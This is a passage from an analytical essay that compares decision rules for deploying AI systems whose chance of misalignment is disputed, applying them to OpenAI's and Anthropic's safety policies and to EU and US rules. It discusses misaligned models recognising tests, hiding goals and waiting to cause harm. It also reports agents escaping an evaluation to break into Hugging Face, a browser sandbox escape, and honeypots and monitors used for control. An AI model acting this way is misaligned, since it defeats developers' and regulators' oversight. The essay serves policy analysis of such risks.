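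Suppose everyone agrees that p is 0.5%, and all three options are available again. A new audit passes half of all systems, but nobody knows how passing relates to misalignment. Misaligned systems might fail because they are careless, or pass because they recognise the test. If all misaligned systems pass, a pass raises p to 1% (0.5%/50%) and a fail lowers it to zero. If they all fail, the effects are reversed. After either result, p could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 1%.

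| | Range of p | Full deployment, lowest expected utility | Restricted deployment, lowest expected utility | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 0.5% | 49.5 | 24.9 | Full deployment |
| After a pass | 0 to 1% | −1.0 | 19.7 | Restricted deployment |
| After a fail | 0 to 1% | −1.0 | 19.7 | Restricted deployment |

A developer who follows maxmin expected utility can predict that she will restrict the system whatever the audit finds. By her present estimate, doing so would lose her almost 25 units of utility, so she would give up nearly that much to avoid seeing the result. Her later choices also rest on incompatible assumptions, because after a pass she acts as if every misaligned system passes the audit, and after a fail she acts as if every misaligned system fails it.

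Minimax regret across the range avoids the reversal here. Over the range from 0 to 1%, the largest regret is 20.7 for full deployment and 70 for restricted deployment, so the rule still favours full deployment. But it does no better than maxmin in general. If p starts between 0.1% and 10%, the same audit widens the range to 0–20%, and minimax regret switches from restricted deployment to withholding, whichever result the audit gives.

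Critics take this conflict between a plan and the later choice, known as dynamic inconsistency, as a reason to reject maxmin. The economist Marciano Siniscalchi defends people who handle it by planning ahead. Such a person predicts what she will choose after each result and selects the best plan that she will carry out. She may turn down free information, such as the audit, because she expects that seeing it would lead her to a choice she now considers worse, much as someone might keep sweets out of the house to avoid eating them.

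In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed removing the conflict by restricting which sets of priors a person may hold. The set must include every combination of the probabilities she might hold after each result. In the example, she would have to allow for p being 1% after a pass and also 1% after a fail, so the range would be 0 to 1% before the audit as well. She would then restrict the system from the start. This makes her consistent, but she has to give up the one thing everyone agreed on, that p is 0.5%.

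Brian Hill, who proposed relying on wider sets of probabilities when the stakes are higher, argued in 2020 that critics apply dynamic consistency to the wrong plans. He thinks it should cover the situations the decision-maker herself expects and plans for, instead of a list fixed by a theorist. On his analysis, she refuses information only when receiving it would compromise other information she had expected to receive. This opportunity cost makes her refusal easier to understand, but she is still better off without the audit.

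Planning ahead may be adequate for a private developer, but a rule that makes ignorance valuable seems dangerous for a regulator, because developers could use it to argue against testing. A regulator could instead decide before the audit how to respond to each result, and then keep to that decision. If p = 0.5% is well supported and nobody knows what the audit result means, the sensible plan is to deploy regardless of the result, though that plan would be much harder to keep to after a widely publicised fail.

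### One deployment or a hundred

As in Stefánsson's example of the chemicals, a regulator can also reach conflicting decisions by judging releases one at a time. Suppose a hundred systems each have an independent 0.1% chance of being misaligned and causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

If the regulator ignores probabilities below a de minimis threshold of 1%, she permits every release in turn, even though she would forbid the whole series if someone proposed it as one project.

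Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, applies this problem to AI, drawing on Johanna Thoma's article *Time for Caution*. The precautionary principle doesn't specify whether to judge choices one at a time or as a set. Releasing one more slightly improved system adds only a tiny risk and has considerable benefits, so the principle may even require the release if that choice is judged alone. It would probably recommend caution if all the decisions to build and deploy advanced AI were judged together. The threshold is also vague, so no single release clearly crosses it.

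Vredenburgh sees no neutral way to choose the scope, and expects culture and politics to decide it. The response to climate change makes her doubt that politicians will look far enough ahead. A regulator could instead set a risk budget, such as a total of 1% for the whole series. That would allow ten releases at 0.1% each and forbid the eleventh, even though it would be no more dangerous than the others. The budget would favour whoever applied first unless the regulator auctioned the places or reserved them for the most useful systems.

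Expected utility does not reverse in this way. Each release is worth 89.9 if it takes place. If the first catastrophe ends the series, the second release takes place with probability 0.999, the third with probability 0.999², and so on:

89.9 × (1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + … + 0.999⁹⁹) ≈ 8,560

The series is worth having because each release in it is worth having. At p = 1%, where a single full deployment has an expected utility of −1, the series would also have negative expected utility. A 9.5% chance of catastrophe is still not small. Someone who finds it intolerable probably thinks the loss is greater than 10,000, and should then also think worse of a single release.

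Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility rule can reverse in the opposite direction. At p = 0.5%, with r(x) = x², one full deployment is worth −0.75, so withholding is better. If a hundred independent deployments go ahead regardless of earlier losses, and the losses add up, the series is worth about 1,550. The many probable gains offset the occasional loss, so a regulator who rejected each release separately would accept them all together. Anyone using this rule also needs to specify its scope in advance.

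The problem becomes harder when one release makes the next more dangerous. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks, which involve an abrupt catastrophe, from accumulative ones, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions until some event causes a collapse. Vredenburgh compares the accumulative kind to a financial crisis. Banks can run down their reserves for years without obvious harm because a bank in difficulty can borrow from others. Eventually, reserves can fall so low that a shock brings down the system. She suggests learning from the stress tests that central banks now use.

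Expected utility can account for this if the risk estimate for each release reflects the systems already in use. Suppose the first release carries a 0.1% risk and each later release carries a risk 0.1 percentage points higher than the one before. The tenth then carries a 1% risk, just above the level at which full deployment becomes worse than withholding, so the developers should stop after nine. A developer that kept using the 0.1% estimate or waited for visible harm would miss this threshold.

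Vredenburgh also objects on moral grounds to relying on visible harm. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think an accident is more likely than careful reflection to lead to an AI ban. Vredenburgh calls the corresponding strategy "deploy and hope for accidents". A regulator who weakened safety rules because an accident would build support for a ban would be using the accident's victims as a means to protect others. The same objection applies to learning by doing if the regulator intends the harm. It applies less clearly, if at all, when she intends the benefits and monitors the system for harm she hopes to avoid.

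### Shared causes of misalignment

The 9.5% figure assumes that the hundred systems fail independently. If developers train them in similar ways, a single flaw might make all of them misaligned. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of such a flaw and no other source of misalignment. The chance of any catastrophe is then only 0.1%, so a 1% threshold permits the whole series, which it would forbid if failures were independent. But if each misaligned system causes a separate loss of 10,000, the flaw would cause a total loss of a million, a hundred times the loss from a single failure.

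If losses add up and do not end the series, its expected utility is 8,990 with or without the shared flaw. But a hundred simultaneous failures may be more than a hundred times as bad as one, for example if no working systems remain to help with the recovery. The series would still be worthwhile until the joint loss reached about ten million. A regulator therefore needs to know how the harms combine as well as how likely each one is.

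Shared causes also affect what one release can reveal about the next. If a shared flaw shows up quickly, the first release tests the other ninety-nine, so staggering them has a high quasi-option value. Even independent releases can help resolve the dispute over p. Fifty releases without a catastrophe are about 185 times as probable if p is 0.1% as they are if p is 10%, so that record would leave little support for the pessimistic estimate. But on that estimate, the chance of all fifty being safe is only about 0.5%, so the pessimist would not agree to the experiment. And if misaligned systems wait to cause harm until many are in use, the record until then will look the same whichever estimate is right, while the number of systems that could fail together keeps growing.

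## The rules behind actual deployment decisions

Developers and governments seldom name a decision rule when they release, restrict or delay an AI system. They announce a choice and give some reasons, so readers have to infer the rule, and several rules often fit. With the payoffs in the running example, expected utility recommends restricted deployment when p, the probability of misalignment, is 1%, and minimax regret recommends it across the whole range from 0.1% to 10%. A restricted release therefore doesn't show which of these rules the developer used, if either, though the stated reasons are more informative.

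### A danger that OpenAI could not rule out

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, ties safeguards to how capable a model is in dangerous fields, and its upper levels are High and Critical. The company has sometimes assumed the higher level when the evidence was unclear. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the agent met the threshold.

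OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company "cannot rule out" this level for Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all agentic uses of the model for risky actions. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. The company planned a general release but initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

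In its August decision, OpenAI acted as if the more dangerous of two possibilities were true, much as maxmin expected utility uses the highest probability of harm in a range. The decision also fits the Rio wording of the precautionary principle, since OpenAI did not wait for certainty before taking protective measures. Expected utility would probably have given the same answer, because tighter security is a small burden compared with the harm from a major cyberattack. The phrase "cannot rule out" doesn't help to tell these rules apart, since it is compatible with a probability of 1% or 60%. However, OpenAI does not appear to have followed maximin, which would have stopped all work on Astra for as long as a catastrophe remained possible.

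The September decision also required OpenAI to judge its safeguards. It concluded that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but gave no figure for the remaining risk. This approach looks most like satisficing, or settling for a result that is good enough.

The Critical rating concerns what Astra can do, not what goals it has. In the running example, a more capable system has a larger loss in the misaligned column, while p stays the same. Capability is also easier to establish. Astra demonstrated its capability by building a chain of exploits that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer, so OpenAI went from suspicion to a firm conclusion in under four weeks. No test can prove so directly that a model has concealed goals, so a precaution meant to last until there is evidence could last indefinitely.

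### A test that helped Astra's case

OpenAI used alignment tests in deciding to release Astra. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and added "honeypots", tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, tried to reach the honeypots in 56% of tests when OpenAI switched off its production safeguards, while Astra never tried to reach them.

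This audit can distinguish between some systems. A model with Sol's habits would pass a single test 44% of the time, so a long series of passes is strong evidence that Astra does not share those habits in that setting. The same passes are much weaker evidence about a system that recognises honeypots. The result may not even carry over to similar settings, since Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 12% of runs in one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulations. OpenAI also added monitors that stop Astra when its reasoning or actions look unauthorised, as a developer would if a pass had lowered its estimate of p but left it uncertain.

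After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. It has written that such measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pause had a defined purpose and a condition for ending, as a delay justified by quasi-option value should.

### Anthropic's lead over its competitors

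Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under earlier versions, Anthropic committed itself not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this with commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists three situations:

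| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay as needed until then |
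| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines a highly capable model as one that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress.

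The table has no row for a close competitor with weak safeguards, which is the situation in the competitor variant. Withholding there prevents only 50 of the 10,000 loss. Anthropic argues that a developer who paused alone in this situation could leave the world less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace. In an April 2026 revision, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments don't cover, but it didn't promise to.

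The policy change is easier to understand as a new payoff table than as a new decision rule. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic assessed its risk in absolute terms, as in the original example. The newer one allows for "marginal risk analysis", which counts only the risk that Anthropic adds to what other systems already pose. In the competitor variant, expected utility and minimax regret both favour deploying throughout the disputed range, so the newer policy could reflect either rule, though it clearly doesn't fit maximin. It also requires Anthropic to explain why the benefits justify the risks, which seems closer to expected utility, though without numbers.

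The argument depends on how sure the developer is that the rival will go ahead. Suppose that withholding would otherwise persuade the rival to hold back as well. If full deployment and withholding are the only options, expected utility gives these thresholds:

| p | Deploying is better if the chance that the rival goes ahead anyway is above |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 1% | 1% |
| 2% | 51% |
| 5% | 81% |
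| 10% | 91% |

A developer who puts p at 10% should deploy only if it is almost certain that a rival is close. Anthropic's first commitment reverses this burden of proof, because it applies only if there is clear evidence that no rival is close. When the evidence is unclear, the policy leaves the decision to the company's judgement. That seems too permissive for anyone whose estimate of p is near the top of the disputed range.

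Two developers could also each cite the other as the reason to proceed, even if both would prefer a joint pause. The second commitment, to match careful rivals, addresses this only if companies can verify each other's safeguards. Anthropic has added checks on its own reasoning for decisions to proceed in which marginal risk analysis plays a major role. It must publish what it knows about its competitors' safeguards, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

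There is a reasonable case against the stricter commitment that Anthropic gave up. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who pushed for the change, says Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. But a commitment is most valuable when the developer would later be tempted to break it, and a policy that leaves more to later judgement protects less against that temptation.

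Anthropic has since voluntarily delayed work on its next frontier model. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved pre-training from November to January. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* (Mathur) reports that no incident prompted the delay, which gives Anthropic time to improve its security and alignment work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading American companies, and estimated that Chinese models are six to twelve months behind. A delay of that length reduces Anthropic's lead without eliminating it, which fits the reasoning of the policy.

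### What stands behind a "low" risk

Anthropic rates the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models in words. In October, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated it "very low, but not fully negligible". The rating was still "very low" in February 2026 and rose to "low" in August. These ratings describe the chance that misalignment leads to a catastrophe, rather than p itself. That chance also depends on whether the system has the means to cause a catastrophe and whether safeguards would stop it.

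Anthropic bases its verbal estimates of misalignment risk mostly on indirect evidence. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) drew on experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates, the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned model, and alignment tests. The August 2026 edition breaks the argument into eight claims, one of which is that severe, undetected misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely". Four claims support this one: that such misalignment is unlikely given experience with earlier models, somewhat unlikely given experiments with adversarially designed training, somewhat unlikely given how Anthropic trained these models, and unlikely given the alignment assessment.

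How far four such claims support "very unlikely" depends on whether they are independent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that "unlikely" means 10% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and that each figure is what someone would conclude from that evidence alone after starting at 50%. If the four pieces of evidence are independent, the odds multiply:

1/9 × 3/7 × 3/7 × 1/9 = 1/441, or a probability of about 0.2%

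If all four rest on the same observation, such as the good behaviour of models in tests, the combined probability might be no lower than 10%. The same words can therefore support almost any value in the disputed range, including some at which full deployment maximises expected utility and others at which withholding does.

The evidence probably does overlap. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's reconstruction of the August argument, describes one claim as resting partly on Anthropic not having observed covert misalignment. That is reassuring only to the extent that Anthropic would have observed it if it existed. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also contains a review of the assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model, but an endorsement from Claude would add little, since a misaligned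 Claude could give one too.

Outside review helps more. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used non-public material to review the February report's argument about automated research (METR, 2026). The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk assessment but agreed that the risk is low. Their agreement is useful, though both assessments depend largely on evidence that Anthropic produces.

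A low rating also assumes that the safeguards work. The August report disclosed a safeguard failure, which involved misuse rather than misalignment. The failure lasted eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the running example, suppose a system's restrictions have a one in ten chance of not operating. The average loss from restricted deployment of a misaligned system then rises from 1,000 to 1,900, and expected utility favours restriction only until p reaches about 1.6%, instead of 2.9%.

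A company's risk rating can change while its actions stay the same. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly after raising its rating, although it had no plans to release an internal model called Model 2. A rise from "very low" to "low" might mean that the risk went from 0.01% to 0.1% or from 0.5% to 3%, and these could call for very different decisions.

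Keeping a model from customers also removes only some of the danger if the company keeps using it. In its August argument, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from outside use unlikely compared with harm from its own internal use. If a misaligned model could do half its damage through internal use alone, withholding it would be worth −5,000 in the misaligned state instead of 0. An unreleased model that the company still uses may therefore be closer to restricted deployment than to withholding.

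### Precaution in European and American rules

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which is close to an expected loss. Its treatment of general-purpose models is more precautionary. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A developer who thinks its model is an exception must argue for the exemption. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the Wingspread Statement does, but the Act imposes duties instead of a ban.

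The code of practice that developers can sign to show compliance endorses the precautionary principle where scientific data do not allow a complete assessment of a systemic risk. Under the code, each developer also defines which risks it will accept. In the running example, a developer could treat p = 10% as acceptable unless the regulator objected. Neither text settles which decision rule applies. Christoph Winter, a legal scholar who edits a commentary on these provisions, told the Institute for Law & AI that many of the most consequential ones have more than one reasonable interpretation.

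American guidance starts from costs and benefits. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the White House budget office to withdraw a 2023 revision of its guidance on regulatory analysis and restore the 2003 text that Farber criticised. When an agency cannot estimate an important benefit, that text suggests a break-even analysis, which means calculating how large the benefit would have to be for the rule to be worthwhile. An agency that wanted to impose restricted deployment could show that the restriction is worthwhile if p is above 0.77%. The restriction would lose about 61 if p were 0.1% and gain about 837 if p were 10%. This presents the dispute usefully, but the agency still has to decide whether p is above the break-even point. The guidance applies to new regulations and not to product releases, so an agency has to justify restricting a system, but a developer does not have to justify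 releasing it.

Amodei has proposed legislation that would change this. As Mathur describes it, developers would have to assess risks before training or internal deployment, government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and regulators could block any that posed unacceptable risks. Anthropic similarly recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its models will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe. It expects to meet that standard itself but doesn't guarantee it.

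Such an argument is often called a safety case. Requiring one moves the burden of proof, but officials still need to decide how strong the case must be. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment. Barrett and colleagues add that a safety case no longer guarantees that anyone understands the system, because companies write these documents under time pressure and increasingly with AI. They propose that decision-makers also state what they do not understand and whether it matters.

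### Radical optionality

Winter and Charlie Bullock, his colleague at LawAI, propose a strategy they call radical optionality. They argue that governments should avoid overregulating AI for now, but quickly build the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they would need to respond to a wide range of developments. Their argument has four premises. AI as transformative as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years. Its capabilities, benefits and risks are profoundly uncertain. A technology with such consequences for national security will inevitably need some government oversight. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so it would be too late to start once the technology exists.

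This is quasi-option reasoning applied to governments instead of products, and it helps when p is in dispute. Suppose a system for reporting and investigating incidents would reduce the loss from a misaligned system by 500. If it cost 0.4, it would be worth having for every p from 0.1% to 10%, so every informed person would support it and nobody would need to choose between expected utility and maxmin. If it cost 1, it would be worth having only for p above 0.2%, and people with lower estimates would object. Radical optionality therefore depends on Winter and Bullock's claim that some policies make AI meaningfully safer while doing little to hinder innovation. Incident reporting is a plausible example, and Mackenzie Arnold, who directs LawAI's work on US policy, called for a mandatory version after the containment failures of summer 2026.

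The strategy helps less with decisions that must be made now. If deployment is irreversible and a developer releases a dangerous system while the government is still building capacity, the government may lose the choice it was preparing to make. Keeping its options open could then require delaying the release, the kind of costly measure the strategy tries to avoid.

To avoid premature regulation, LawAI has also proposed "automatability triggers", under which a law would take effect only once an AI tool could check compliance cheaply. In its example, a law on exporting models with risky capabilities, the tool must have error rates of at most 1% and cost at most $10,000 per check. This could work for capabilities, but it would delay a law on misalignment until someone invented a test for misalignment, and the lack of such a test is what makes the deployment decision hard.

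### When the developer and the public have different payoffs

The running example doesn't specify whose gains and losses it counts. If they are the public's, the developer's own may be quite different. Suppose the developer receives 40% of the benefit of an aligned system and can lose at most 500, the value of the company, because bankruptcy limits what it has to pay.

| Option | Developer, aligned | Developer, misaligned | Public, aligned | Public, misaligned |
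|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | +40 | −500 | +100 | −10,000 |
| Restricted deployment | +12 | −500 | +30 | −1,000 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Restriction now has no value for the developer. It reduces the public's loss from 10,000 to 1,000, but either loss would bankrupt the developer, so full deployment dominates restricted deployment. A developer that maximises its own expected utility will deploy fully until p reaches about 7.4%, compared with 0.77% for the public.

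| Rule | Developer's choice | Public's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, p = 1% | Full deployment | Restricted deployment |
| Expected utility, p = 5% | Full deployment | Withholding |
| Minimax regret, p from 0.1% to 10% | Full deployment | Restricted deployment |
| Maxmin expected utility, p from 0.1% to 10% | Withholding | Withholding |

Two people can therefore agree on p and on the decision rule and still disagree about a release. Maxmin gives both the same answer here, but the margin is narrow for the developer, whose lowest expected utility from full deployment is −14. If withholding would reduce the developer's utility by more than 14, through lost customers or a lower share price, maxmin would favour full deployment as well.

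Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 makes such costs more than hypothetical. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, and each of its seven founders holds a stake worth more than $20 billion. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes legal experts who think commercial pressure could affect safety decisions that hurt the share price, such as delaying a risky model. Shortly before the listing, the company activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report.

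Anthropic's structure should narrow the gap between its payoffs and the public's. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against its mission, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the seven directors. But NPR reports that the company's seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and have the support of a majority of voting shareholders. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School thinks founders and employees could use this power in a dispute over whether to delay a model for a few months of further tests.

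The delays at both companies show that developers sometimes accept large costs for safety. Some of that caution may also be in their own interest, since an incident can drive away customers or bring regulation. Neither motive reliably makes developers account for the harm a catastrophe would do to other people. A regulator could use liability to bring the developer's payoffs closer to the public's, but a company cannot lose more than it is able to pay. In the example, a developer facing unlimited liability on paper would still lose only 500. Compulsory insurance could raise that limit, although an insurer would have to estimate p to set the premium. A regulator could instead decide which systems to release, which avoids relying on the developer's payoffs, but it would have to choose a decision rule itself.
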